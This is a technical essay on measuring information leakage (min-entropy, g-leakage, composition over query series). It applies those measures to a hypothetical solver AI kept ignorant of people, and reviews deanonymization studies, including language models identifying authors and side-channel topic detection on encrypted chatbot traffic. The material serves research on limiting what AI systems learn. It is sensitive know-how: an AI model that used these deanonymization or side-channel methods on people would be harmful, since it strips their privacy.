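Measuring leakage as a ratio can make a trivial leak look as bad as a serious one. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a program that reveals one user's password. For someone who wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For someone who wants any one password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues also measure the difference between the gains before and after the leak, which makes particular sense if the gains are sums of money.

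For a known prior, they found a quick way to calculate the largest difference a query could make to any observer. It is the average amount of probability that the query shifts from some secrets to others. A chain or a lattice shifts 1/2 of the probability among the institute's four projects, and a network shifts 5/12, for an average of 0.47. If the best and worst outcomes of any guess an observer might act on differ by at most £1 million, the query is worth at most about £470,000 to that observer. A gambler who could bet on the projects at the original odds would make exactly this maximum on average.

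### Limits that hold for every observer

The institute seldom knows who is watching, what they already believe or what they would gain from a guess. It needs a limit that holds whatever the answers are. The min-entropy capacity of a channel is its largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, and there is a simple formula for it. Take the largest entry in each column of the table, add these up and take the logarithm:

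C = log₂ Σ max p(q | s).

The sum for the institute's table is 3/4 + 3/4 + 1 = 2.5, so the capacity is 1.32 bits. This equals the leakage calculated above because the observer thought the four projects equally likely, and equal probabilities always produce the maximum leakage.

The formula is simplest for a deterministic channel, in which each secret always produces the same query. Every entry is then 0 or 1, and the column for each possible query contains a 1, so the sum is the number of distinguishable queries. The capacity is the logarithm of that number. If the institute's software turns every problem into one of 64 standard forms, and the project determines which, the capacity is 6 bits. Smith showed that measuring by mutual information gives the same capacity for deterministic channels.

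Chance can only lower the figure, since no probability exceeds 1. Counting the distinguishable queries therefore gives an upper limit even if nobody knows the probabilities in the table. The count must include every difference the observer can detect. If a query can take 64 forms and arrive in any of 16 time slots, there are 1,024 distinguishable queries and the limit is 10 bits.

The count is harder when the observer can influence the query, as a solver does when its answer prompts a follow-up. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) shows that for a deterministic system it is enough to find the observer's most revealing strategy and count the outputs that could follow from it. The observer learns no more by acting at random.

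Alvim and colleagues build on an earlier result, the Miracle Theorem, which extends the limit from exact guesses to every gain function without negative gains. For these functions, min-entropy capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage, whatever the observer wants or believed beforehand.

The institute's table can be used to follow the short proof. No project produces a chain more than 3/4 of the time. So whatever the observer guesses on seeing a chain, the expected gain from those occasions is at most 3/4 of what the observer would gain by making the same guess every time, without seeing any query. That is at most 3/4 of the best expected gain before the query. The same argument gives a limit of 3/4 for a lattice and 1 for a network. The three limits add up to 2.5, so the query can multiply the expected gain by at most 2.5. The competitor who wanted a rough idea of the project achieved a factor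 of 2. Min-entropy capacity is also an upper bound on the mutual information.

Knowing the observer's prior doesn't allow a tighter limit unless the prior rules out some secrets. Alvim and colleagues show that otherwise the leakage always reaches the full capacity under a gain function that rewards a correct guess in inverse proportion to the secret's prior probability. They illustrate this with a cancer test that detects 90 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7 per cent of healthy people, in a population where one person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 per cent to 9.4 per cent. The best single guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if the reward for correctly guessing "cancer" is 124 times the reward for correctly guessing "no cancer", the leakage is 0.87 bits, which is the test's capacity.

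With the same kind of payment, the leak about project number 617 is 1 bit instead of 0.0014. That is still less than the 10 bits the observer would get from a yes, because every measure here is an average over the queries that might have occurred. A capacity limits how much an institute should expect to lose from a query, but a single query can reveal more than that.

### Secrets that nobody types in

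The institute never tells the solver its project's name, who funds it, or how its staff think. The solver could infer these things only because they are correlated with what the institute types.

Leakage about a secret that never enters the channel is called Dalenius leakage, after the statistician Tore Dalenius. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork attributed to him the goal that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. She used a parable to show that no useful database can meet this goal. If someone knows only that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, a table of Lithuanian women's heights reveals his height, even though he isn't in it. *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, a 2014 talk by Smith, called this account unfair to Dalenius, who had proposed to "discard the notion of elimination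 of disclosure" and to weigh the amount disclosed against the benefit.

Suppose a drug company funds the institute's biology projects and an electricity company funds its energy projects, and the observer knows this. Before seeing the query, the observer has an even chance of naming the funder. If the query shows a chain, the funder is certainly the drug company. If it shows a lattice, the probability that the funder is the electricity company is 3/4, and if it shows a network, that probability is 5/6. On average, the observer now names the funder correctly 7/8 of the time, so the query has leaked 0.81 bits about the funder even though it doesn't mention money.

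Alvim and colleagues proved that Dalenius leakage cannot exceed the min-entropy capacity of the original channel, whatever the correlation, even if nobody has discovered it yet. In their example, a person's favourite dish may be harmless information today but not after researchers link that diet to a disease. Mestel later found that the limit cannot be lowered, because there are always correlated secrets for which the leakage comes as close to it as one likes.

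This is the most useful of these theorems for a solver that is meant to stay ignorant of people. The facts its designers want to keep from it, such as what people approve of, are not inputs to anything, and nobody can list them all or say how each one affects the choice of problems. If a query can take only 64 distinguishable forms, it leaks at most 6 bits about any of them. This limit depends only on the number of forms, so it can be calculated without listing the possible secrets or knowing their probabilities.

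However, the limit is of little help for short secrets. Whether the senders sleep, for example, is a yes-or-no question, so 1 bit is enough to answer it. The limit also rules out almost nothing for free text, which can take so many forms that the limit for a problem of 2,000 characters is about 16,000 bits.

An analyst can get a smaller figure from a table of probabilities, but the theorem then applies only to secrets that affect the query through the table's rows. The four-project table yields 1.32 bits for the funder because the funder affects the type of problem only by determining the field. That figure does not limit what the notation reveals about where the mathematician who wrote the problem trained, since that has little to do with the project. To cover this too, the table would need a row for every combination of project and mathematician, and columns that distinguish different notations.

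### What the numbers depend on

Leakage depends heavily on what the observer already believes. If the observer has read the institute's job advertisements and gives the vaccine a probability of 85 per cent and the other projects 5 per cent each, the first problem raises the chance of a correct guess only from 0.85 to 0.8875. The leakage is then 0.06 bits instead of 1.32, although the institute has behaved in the same way. A low figure may therefore mean only that the observer could probably have guessed the secret already.

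Backes, Berg and Köpf write in *Non-Uniform Distributions in Quantitative Information-Flow* that existing methods either took the worst case over many priors, which overstates the leak, or assumed that all secrets were equally likely, which often isn't true. An analyst can at least guess at a realistic prior for an outsider. It is hard to say what a realistic prior would be for a solver that has never encountered people, and some of the solver's starting beliefs may be wrong. In *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi combine vulnerability with a measure based on the observer's beliefs, but someone would still have to find out what the solver believes. The worst case seems the safer choice here, even though it overstates the leak.

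The measures also assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose a query contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the secret is the two primes. Only one pair fits, so by every measure in this section the query leaks the secret completely, even if no computer could find the primes in a thousand years. Smith acknowledged that an observer might be unable to work out which secrets fit an output, and suggested combining these measures with the theory of computational difficulty used in cryptography. The figures may therefore be much too high for an outsider with ordinary computers. But it would be unwise to reduce them for this reason when the observer is a solver being built to do calculations people can't.

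The figures depend on who draws up the table. An analyst may overlook a possible secret and can seldom fill in the cells from experience. The institute pursues one project at a time, so nobody can watch it start each of 1,024 projects a hundred times. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) describes statistical methods that estimate leakage from trial runs of a system, including a software tool called leakiEst. These methods need a huge number of runs when there are many possible secrets and outputs, as there are when the output is a page of mathematics.

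An analyst would sort problems into a few types, as in the example above. This keeps the table manageable but hides part of the leak, because two chain problems that share a column may look different to an observer who reads them. How much this matters depends on the observer. Kawamoto and Given-Wilson (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems*, model observers who confuse some outputs with others, which can lower the leakage. A human competitor might well notice only the type of problem, but a solver has to read every symbol. For the solver, a table of types with correct probabilities gives a minimum for the capacity, and a count of all the distinguishable texts gives a maximum. In the institute's case these are 1.32 and about 16,000 bits.

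## How to add up leakage over a long series of queries

Even if each query leaks only a twentieth of a bit, an institute that sends ten a day sends thousands in a year, and the leaks can add up. The total depends on how much later queries repeat what earlier ones revealed.

### The chain rule

Mutual information is the average drop in the observer's uncertainty. Over a series of queries Q₁, …, Qₙ, that uncertainty falls from H(S) to H(S | Q₁), then to H(S | Q₁, Q₂), and so on. The total drop is the sum of the steps:

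I(S; Q₁, …, Qₙ) = I(S; Q₁) + I(S; Q₂ | Q₁) + … + I(S; Qₙ | Q₁, …, Qₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule. Each term is what a query reveals, on average, to an observer who has seen all the earlier ones. If no term exceeds c bits, n queries leak at most nc bits. They also can't leak more than H(S), because that is all the uncertainty the observer had at the start. At a twentieth of a bit per query, an observer needs at least 200 queries to be certain which of 1,024 equally likely projects the institute is pursuing.

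The analyst has to measure what each query leaks given the earlier ones, because two queries that leak nothing separately may together leak a whole bit, as happened with two channels, the order of the problems and the usage records. Adding up separate measurements is safe only if the queries are independent once the secret is fixed. That is unlikely for an institute where the same mathematician may write every problem for a month.

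Min-entropy leakage, which tracks the observer's best guess, doesn't add up this way even for independent queries. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that the institute works on energy rather than biology, and each problem contains a sign of the field that is right nine times in ten. One sign of biology only makes the two fields equally likely, so after one problem the observer's best guess is right no more often than before, and the leakage is zero. Two signs of biology change the best guess to biology. With two problems the observer is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time instead of 90, so the two queries together leak 0.11 bits, although each alone leaks nothing.

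Adding min-entropy capacities avoids this mistake, because a capacity covers every prior, but the total can be far too high. In an example from Kawamoto and colleagues, a secret has three possible values, one with a probability of only 1 per cent, and the observer sees ten noisy outputs. The true min-entropy leakage is 0.13 bits. The ten capacities add up to 4.11 bits, although a secret with three values can't hold more than 1.58 bits. Setting the improbable value aside and allowing for the resulting error lowers the limit to 0.74 bits.

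### One secret or many

The institute's four projects from the last section show how differently leakage can grow in two cases. In the first, the institute keeps one project throughout and picks each problem's type independently, with the probabilities given for that project. In the second, it picks a new project at random for every problem. The table gives the leakage in bits, about the single project in the first case and about the whole list of projects in the second.

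| Problems sent | One project throughout | A new project each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 9.53 |

For independent secrets, Kawamoto and colleagues prove that the leakages add exactly, so the total in the last column grows linearly with the number of queries. For one fixed secret, the leakage levels off just below the 2 bits the secret holds.

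The last few hundredths of a bit come from the vaccine and the enzyme. Both produce a chain problem three times in four, and an observer who has seen only chains can't tell them apart. The chance that either project produces nothing but chains is (3/4)ⁿ, which is 5.6 per cent after ten problems. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, prove that this pattern is general. In the long run, each further query multiplies the remaining uncertainty by a constant factor, and the two secrets that are hardest to tell apart determine that factor. The measure of how easily repeated queries separate two secrets s and t is their Chernoff information,

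−min log₂ Σ p(q | s)^λ p(q | t)^(1−λ),

where the sum is over queries and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. The vaccine and the enzyme have only chains in common, each with probability 3/4, so the sum is 3/4 whatever λ is. The Chernoff information is 0.415 bits, and each query leaves three-quarters of the uncertainty.

If two projects produce every type of problem with the same probabilities, no number of queries will distinguish them, and the leakage levels off below the entropy of the secret. The result also assumes that the analyst knows the probabilities and that the queries are independent once the secret is fixed. It describes the long run, but Wu and colleagues found that for moderate numbers of queries the upper and lower bounds in their proofs were often far apart.

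All these figures are averages over the series that might have occurred, and a real series can leak more or less. For example, the observer who has read the job advertisements is already 85 per cent sure that the institute is working on the vaccine. If it is, but it sends a network problem, that probability drops to 77 per cent, so the query has made the observer less sure of the truth. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Alvim, 2025) distinguishes average leakage, which suits someone deciding whether to run a system at all, from the leakage of a single run. Its measure for single runs separates what the observer believes from the distribution the analyst uses to judge the observer's success. An institute needs a measure of this kind to find out what last month's queries revealed.

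### From bits to wrong guesses

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, converts a number of bits into an error rate. Suppose an observer names one of K equally likely secrets and is wrong with probability e. An informant who wanted to tell this observer the truth could first report whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit. In the fraction e of cases where it was wrong, the informant would then name the true secret, which takes at most log₂ K bits. The observer's remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + e log₂ K. It was log₂ K at the start, so the queries must have leaked at least

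(1 − e) log₂ K − 1 bits.

An observer needs at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits to name one of 1,024 projects with an error rate of 10 per cent. If each query leaks at most a twentieth of a bit given the earlier ones, that takes at least 160 queries, or sixteen days at ten a day. With an error rate of 50 per cent, the observer needs at least 4 bits, or 80 queries. These are minimums, and the observer will need many more queries if they mostly repeat one another.

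For a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the senders sleep, the formula gives a negative number, which is no use as a lower bound. But an observer with an error rate of 10 per cent still needs at least 0.53 bits, as in the example of the unreliable witness to the coin toss. That could take as few as eleven queries at the same rate of leakage. An institute that keeps its project secret for three weeks might therefore reveal on the second day whether its staff sleep.

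The guarantee is also weak when the total leakage is small, because mutual information is an average. If the total is 2 bits, Fano's inequality shows only that the observer is wrong at least 70 per cent of the time. A min-entropy capacity of 2 bits is a much stronger guarantee, because the observer's chance of a correct guess can then grow at most fourfold, from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 256.

### What order adds

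A list of n different problems contains everything in the unordered set plus the order. There are n! possible orders, so the order can hold up to log₂(n!) bits, which is about 61 for 20 problems and 525 for 100. The chain rule splits the leakage in the same way:

I(S; list) = I(S; set) + I(S; order | set).

An analyst who adds up leakage one query at a time, as in the chain rule, is measuring the ordered list. That total already includes the order, so adding another 61 bits would count it twice. The separate figure is useful to someone who has measured leakage only from the set of problems the institute sends, and wants to know how much more could leak if the observer also sees their order.

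The order of the problems can carry more information per problem as the list gets longer, about 3 bits per problem for a list of 20 and more than 5 for a list of 100. But a real institute can't use every order, because some problems need the answers to others. If the 20 problems form ten pairs and the second of each pair needs the answer to the first, each pair halves the number of possible orders, and the maximum falls from 61 bits to 51. If every problem needs the answer to the one before, only one order is possible, so the order reveals nothing beyond the problems themselves. The order is probably most informative when the problems are independent and staff send the most urgent first, because the list then ranks what the institute cares about.

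### Logarithmic or linear

The bounds so far need a leakage figure for each query. Mestel showed that for some systems the design alone determines how fast leakage grows. He considered a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states and two users, Alice and Bob. At each step, both users send an input and receive an output. Alice has the secret, and Bob chooses his inputs to learn as much as he can. In a solver's case, Alice is the institute's staff, Bob is the solver, and the system is the software between them.

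As the last section explained, the leakage of a deterministic system is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes Bob might see. Mestel proved that this number grows either exponentially with the number of steps, n, or in proportion to nᵏ for some fixed k. In the exponential case, leakage grows linearly with n. In the polynomial case, it grows like k log₂ n, or stops growing if k is 0. No such system leaks at an intermediate rate, such as the square root of n. An algorithm can determine which case applies, and find k in the polynomial case, in time polynomial in the size of the system's description.

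The simplest linear system is a relay that passes on whatever Alice sends. Each step carries a new bit, so 1,000 steps carry 1,000 bits.

Mestel's example of logarithmic flow is a scheduler for a resource that Alice and Bob share. Bob has priority at first. Alice gets the resource when she first asks for it and keeps it until a step when she doesn't ask, after which Bob has priority for good. If Bob asks for the resource at every step, he learns only when he lost it and when he got it back. Alice can choose these two moments in about n²/2 ways over n steps, so the leakage is about 2 log₂ n − 1 bits, which is 19 bits after 1,000 steps and 39 after a million. If the scheduler let Alice interrupt as often as she liked, she could send Bob a bit at every step by asking or not asking, and the flow would be linear.

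An institute that freely chooses each problem is using a relay, and only the size of the secret limits how much it leaks. Software with stricter rules could reduce the leakage. Suppose the solver works through a fixed programme of public problems, and staff may suspend the programme once, for as long as they like. The timing of the suspension then leaks no more than Alice's use of the scheduler does, although the problems staff send during the suspension leak separately.

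Mestel suggests treating linear flow as dangerous and logarithmic flow as safe, because logarithmic flow improves Bob's chance of guessing a secret by at most a power of n. This makes sense for a long cryptographic key, but it offers little reassurance for a 10-bit project, since the scheduler can leak 10 bits in under fifty steps. He accepts that the label won't suit every situation, and that the exact amount leaked in a given number of steps may matter more.

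The theorem restricts only the system. Bob may have unlimited memory and use any strategy, so the theorem is useful when Bob is a solver of unknown ability. But it covers only deterministic systems, which excludes software that adds random delays or picks problems at random. In 2019 Mestel left open the question of how leakage grows in probabilistic systems, which he thought formidable because counting the outcomes is no longer enough. An analyst can still get an upper limit by pretending that Alice controls every random choice, because the theorem also holds for systems in which she does. This limit is pessimistic because it counts random delays as part of the signal, though they may have been added to hide it. Mestel also left open the case of more than two users, though he expected the same division to hold there.

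### When answers shape the next question

A passive observer only watches. An adaptive observer does something, sees the result and chooses the next move accordingly.

Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, studied how much an observer questioning a system with a fixed secret gains by choosing each question based on earlier replies, rather than following a list drawn up in advance. The difference can be huge. Suppose one of 1,000 numbered envelopes contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains the number of the envelope with the bit. An adaptive observer needs to open at most two envelopes to find the secret, because the first either contains it or shows where it is. An observer with a fixed list may have to open 999.

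However, a long enough fixed list of questions always reveals at least as much as an adaptive strategy. If the strategy asks at most l questions in a row and uses h different questions in all, a list that repeats each of the h questions l times is enough. This works because each reply depends only on the secret and the question, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. If the replies contain no randomness, the list needs each question only once. In Boreale and Pampaloni's example of a hospital database, an attacker wants to find one patient among ten. Two adaptive questions yield 2.45 bits, while a fixed list that asks for postcode, discharge date and age yields 2.92. No strategy can yield more, because two pairs of patients agree on all three. Boreale and Pampaloni also show that with no limit on the number of questions, both kinds of observer end up with the same information, so the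 only advantage of adapting is needing fewer questions.

A solver is passive if the institute fixed its list of problems beforehand, or if nobody reads the solver's answers until every problem has been sent. It becomes adaptive once staff read an answer before deciding what to send next. Its answers then serve as the observer's questions, and the next problem serves as the reply. The institute's follow-up revealed which of the solver's two shapes it preferred, which leaked at most 1 bit. If the solver had returned sixteen equally good shapes, the follow-up could have leaked up to 4 bits. The solver doesn't have to plan this, since it gets the same information whether it lists every tie because it was trained to be thorough or because it is curious about people.

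Boreale and Pampaloni's reassurance applies only partly here. A solver can return too many different answers to list, so the gain in speed from adapting may be very large. They also assume the system keeps no memory between questions, but the institute's staff remember earlier answers and change their plans.

The chain rule still holds as long as c is the most that a query can leak after any earlier queries and any answers the solver might have given. An estimate of c from old logs covers only the answers in those logs. A different solver, or the same one after retraining, might return answers that lead staff to reveal more.

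*Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) proves a similar bound for an observer trying to tell which of two projects is under way, such as a vaccine or a battery. Suppose that switching from one project to the other changes the probability of any event in a session by at most ε, whatever happened in earlier sessions. The proof replaces the sessions of one project with those of the other, one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event in the whole record by at most ε, so q sessions change it by at most qε. If ε is 0.01 and the two projects are equally likely, fifty sessions raise the observer's chance of picking the right one from 50 per cent to at most 75 per cent.

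*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) gives a measure that bounds how much a series of releases reveals about one chosen property of the data, without requiring a known prior. Under this measure, leakage also adds up across releases when the observer adapts. Such bounds let people set a limit on total disclosure in advance.

### Secrets that change

Changing projects often may not protect an institute. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, found that frequent changes to a secret can increase leakage if they follow a pattern that the observer can infer. For example, employees who must choose a new password every month may add the number of the month to the old one. Each change gives an attacker another chance to notice the rule and so predict every later password. Likewise, if the institute always alternates between biology and energy, an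 observer who has noticed this needs only one bit to know the field of every future project. If the institute chose between the two fields at random, the observer would need another bit for each new project.

Mardziel and colleagues also let the observer choose when to act. A competitor who must decide on a fixed date whether to hire biologists may find that the institute has just changed direction, making the old evidence useless. A competitor who can wait until highly confident does better, with an expected gain that never falls as the time available increases. They also found that observers who can influence what the system does may learn exponentially more than those who can't, which is another reason to keep a solver's answers from shaping later problems.

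Their model distinguishes several things an observer might want to learn, including the current secret, its value at some past date, the whole history, and the rule that produces new values. A competitor probably cares most about the current project. For a solver meant to stay ignorant of people, leaking the rule is more serious, because the rule describes how people choose. Each new project is a fresh secret, so the total leakage about projects can keep rising linearly for as long as the institute operates. The way its directors choose projects may stay the same for decades, so it behaves like the fixed secret in the table, and each project the solver identifies is one more observation of it.

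## What has been inferred from real series of queries

The calculations in the last two sections give limits on what a series of queries can reveal. Researchers have also measured leakage directly by collecting queries and other writing from real people and checking how much an observer could infer about them. In nearly all of these experiments the observer already knew a lot about the world, so the results need discounting when applied to a solver that doesn't.

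### Search logs

On 4 August 2006 the internet company AOL published about twenty million web searches, made by more than 650,000 customers over three months, for researchers to use. AOL had replaced each customer's name with a number, but it used the same number for all of that customer's searches, so anyone could read them together. Reporters at The New York Times looked into customer 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people called Arnold. These searches led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it.

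Singling out one person in a country of 300 million takes about 28 bits of information. The name of a town of 11,000 people provides nearly 15 of those bits. A surname shared by one person in 2,000 provides 11 more, which leaves five or six people to telephone. The AOL case doesn't show how many of the company's other customers would have been as easy to find.

Jones and colleagues, in *I know what you did last summer* (2007), used simple classifiers to predict a user's sex, age and location from a series of searches, then combined the predictions into a list of candidates. The list was 300 to 600 times shorter than chance would allow, a gain of 8 to 9 bits, and the method remained surprisingly accurate after they removed names and similar details. Among 650,000 users, such a list would still contain more than a thousand people.

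Classifiers like these learn from users whose age, sex and location are on record. A solver has no such records, so it might detect groups among its problems, but it couldn't identify one group as coming from older people or from another country.

### Language models as observers

The reporters' method took skilled work for each person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) automated it with large language models. The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had the models look for each person's account among about 89,000.

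The system could decline to answer. When Lermen and colleagues set its confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found the correct account for 45.1 per cent of the people. An older method, which compares attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found it for 0.1 per cent. The success rate would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, because everyone in this test had been willing to link the two accounts.

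Another of their experiments shows how evidence adds up over a series. They took Reddit users who had discussed films in two separate places and tried to match each user's activity across the two, using only opinions about films. With the threshold set so that 90 per cent of matches would be correct, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

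The models in these experiments had two sets of writing to compare. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, without web access or samples of anyone's writing, and asked who wrote it. One test set was 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. When the prompt also included the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, the model named the right one for about 76 per cent of a sample of 2,000 reviews. If every name on the list was equally likely beforehand, that is a min-entropy leakage of at least 11.4 bits from one review, out of the 11.8 needed to pick a name from the list.

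Desai and colleagues also tested how much of this came from the subject alone. For each of 34 recent papers on language processing, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two researchers working on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 per cent of cases. This rose to 53 per cent when it had the title and abstract, and to 76 per cent when it had the full text and had to name an author. The model could therefore identify some authors from their subject alone, but it identified many more when it also had details of how they had handled it.

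Nearly all of this depends on what the model had read before. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person's name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit comments from accounts it didn't know, it succeeded about 8 per cent of the time at maximum reasoning effort and never at the lower settings. A solver that has never read anyone's writing is like a model that rates every name 0, so it would get almost none of those 11 bits. An outsider with an ordinary language model would get them from any text that the institute's staff wrote in their own words.

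A less knowledgeable observer can still tell that two queries come from the same person. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines services that strip the user's name and address from a prompt before passing it to an AI company. The researchers took real conversations between software developers and AI coding agents and removed user names, project names, file paths and web addresses. In half of the conversations, the user wrote fewer than about 58 words. The researchers then treated the earlier conversations as the company's records and tried to match the latest ones to those records.

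In the tests with no time gap between the records and the new conversations, the method linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of the developers already on record, who numbered only about thirty. It also falsely matched up to 10 per cent of the developers who were not on record. Random guessing at the same error rate linked at most 5 per cent. On a much larger set of general chatbot conversations, the method linked about 10 per cent of users, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Matching was harder with older records but stayed well above chance.

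Pham and colleagues did most of this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model trained on human data produces to represent a text's meaning. But on the chatbot conversations, counting common four-character strings worked about as well, and that requires no knowledge of people or of what the words mean. They also grouped conversations by author without any records of who wrote them. These groups scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude groupings such as putting all the conversations in one group.

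Of the results in this literature, these should worry the designers of a blind solver most, because a solver that remembers earlier problems already has everything the string-counting method needs. It could infer that its problems come from a few sources with stable habits, which is the beginning of a human model. It remains unclear whether people's habits can show as much in formal problems as in English prompts.

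### What a research programme gives away

Institutions' searches can also reveal their intentions. A search of a patent database may describe an invention before anyone has filed it, and a search of a genetic database may contain the sequence a laboratory is studying. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines AI research agents that read a company's private documents while also searching the open web. An observer who sees only the web searches tries to predict the agent's research questions, answer questions about the private documents, and make true statements about them without being given a question. An agent can leak the documents piece by piece through many searches that may each look harmless.

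*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer with much less information, such as an internet provider that sees which websites an agent visits but not what it searches for or reads. A research agent typically visits 70 to 140 sites for one request. Jeong and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4o five requests with the sites they had led to, then had it reconstruct twenty other requests from the sites alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, a second model gave the reconstructions 0.77 for having the same purpose as the original and 0.52 for naming the same things.

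The test is small, and part of each score takes very little information to achieve. When the observer saw only 2 per cent of the sites, which is one or two of them, the scores were still 0.35 and 0.28. Even so, the gap between purpose and detail matters for an institute whose competitor mainly wants to know its field. Most of the sites were also redundant, since hiding 60 per cent of them left the score for purpose almost unchanged.

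Jeong and colleagues also took 35 fictional people from an existing dataset, which lists 32 traits for each, and had an agent carry out a week of requests for each person. The observer inferred six to ten traits with a score above 0.7 for most of these people after three sessions, and usually twelve to fourteen after seven. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and being a military veteran (0.90), but most Americans have insurance and are not veterans, so an observer who always guessed the more common answer would also do well. The increase from three sessions to seven is better evidence that the observer learned from the requests, because always guessing the more common answer doesn't become more accurate with more sessions.

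An AI can also identify people from the research they pursue. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews in which scientists explained how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent with web access the profiles of 33 of these scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and Lermen and colleagues judged 9 of the names correct, though they could not confirm them all. On other profiles, a search of this kind cost between one and four dollars.

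A formal problem that identifies a project could identify the institute in the same way, if only a few groups work on that project. The observer would need access to the scientific literature, just as Jeong's observer needs to know what a clinic's website is for. A solver without such knowledge would learn only that certain labels tend to occur together. If it works on formal problems, it could still learn much about the project, since how the objects in a problem relate to one another may be most of what there is to know.

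### Encrypted traffic

Encrypted text is the least informative input in these studies. A chatbot usually sends its answer over the network a few characters at a time, and encryption hides the characters but not the size of each piece. *NetEcho* (2025) surveys what this exposes in seven kinds of deployment. It explains how an eavesdropper can use the sizes of the pieces to estimate the length of each word, or only the combined length when a piece contains several words.

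In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these sizes and the times between pieces to detect a topic. They had a language model write a hundred versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one a hundred times to 28 commercial AI models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering questions from the encrypted answers. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where guessing scores about 50 per cent and 100 per cent is perfect.

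An eavesdropper would more often be looking for something rare. For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the classifier could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. Such a detector would reveal almost nothing about a conversation on average, but the average hides the rare correct alarms, each of which would reveal more than 13 bits.

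However, the projection is fragile because the experiment had too few unrelated questions to measure an error rate that low. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, a single false alarm would have meant that about 94 per cent of the alarms in the projected traffic were false, for an eavesdropper who accepts catching only one target conversation in twenty.

Timing was a much weaker signal than size. For one Mistral model, sizes alone gave a score of 100 per cent and times alone gave 64 per cent. Jeong and colleagues also found that adding visit times to the list of sites an agent visited did not consistently improve results. So the timing of an institute's problems may reveal little about their subject, although it can show when people work.

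These signals are in the answers, which the solver produced itself, so it learns nothing new from them. They matter for outsiders, who can train a classifier without inside knowledge if they can send their own problems to the same solver.

### When the inputs are formal

Formal notation may not hide most of this for an institute, even though it removes the words. Kumar, Novak and colleagues tested a similar idea on search logs in *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*. They replaced every word with a meaningless code, using the same code whenever the word recurred. They could still recover part of the log statistically, because common words produce common codes, and another search log shows which words are common.

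Renaming the variables and definitions in a formal problem has the same weakness. An outsider can compare the pattern of the renamed symbols with a public library of mathematics. A solver doesn't need this comparison, because a formal problem must contain or refer to the rules that its symbols obey, so the solver can still see that a group renamed "G17" is a group.

Formal languages also leave room for style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bisztray and colleagues in which a classifier was 95.4 per cent accurate at identifying which of five language models had written a piece of computer code. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. Because models wrote all the code, the result isn't direct evidence about programmers or mathematicians. Desai and colleagues mention other work in which language models recognised machine authors by surface cues and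 failed once researchers controlled for those cues. This suggests that software that rewrites every problem in one standard layout would remove much of this signal.

Software that disguises a writer's style can't remove clues that come from the content. When Desai and colleagues had an AI rewrite texts to disguise their style, the success rate for identifying who wrote private peer reviews fell from about 41 per cent to 15. Opus 5.5's success rate on research papers fell only from 35 per cent to 31. A formal problem is probably more like the papers than the reviews, since most of it is content.

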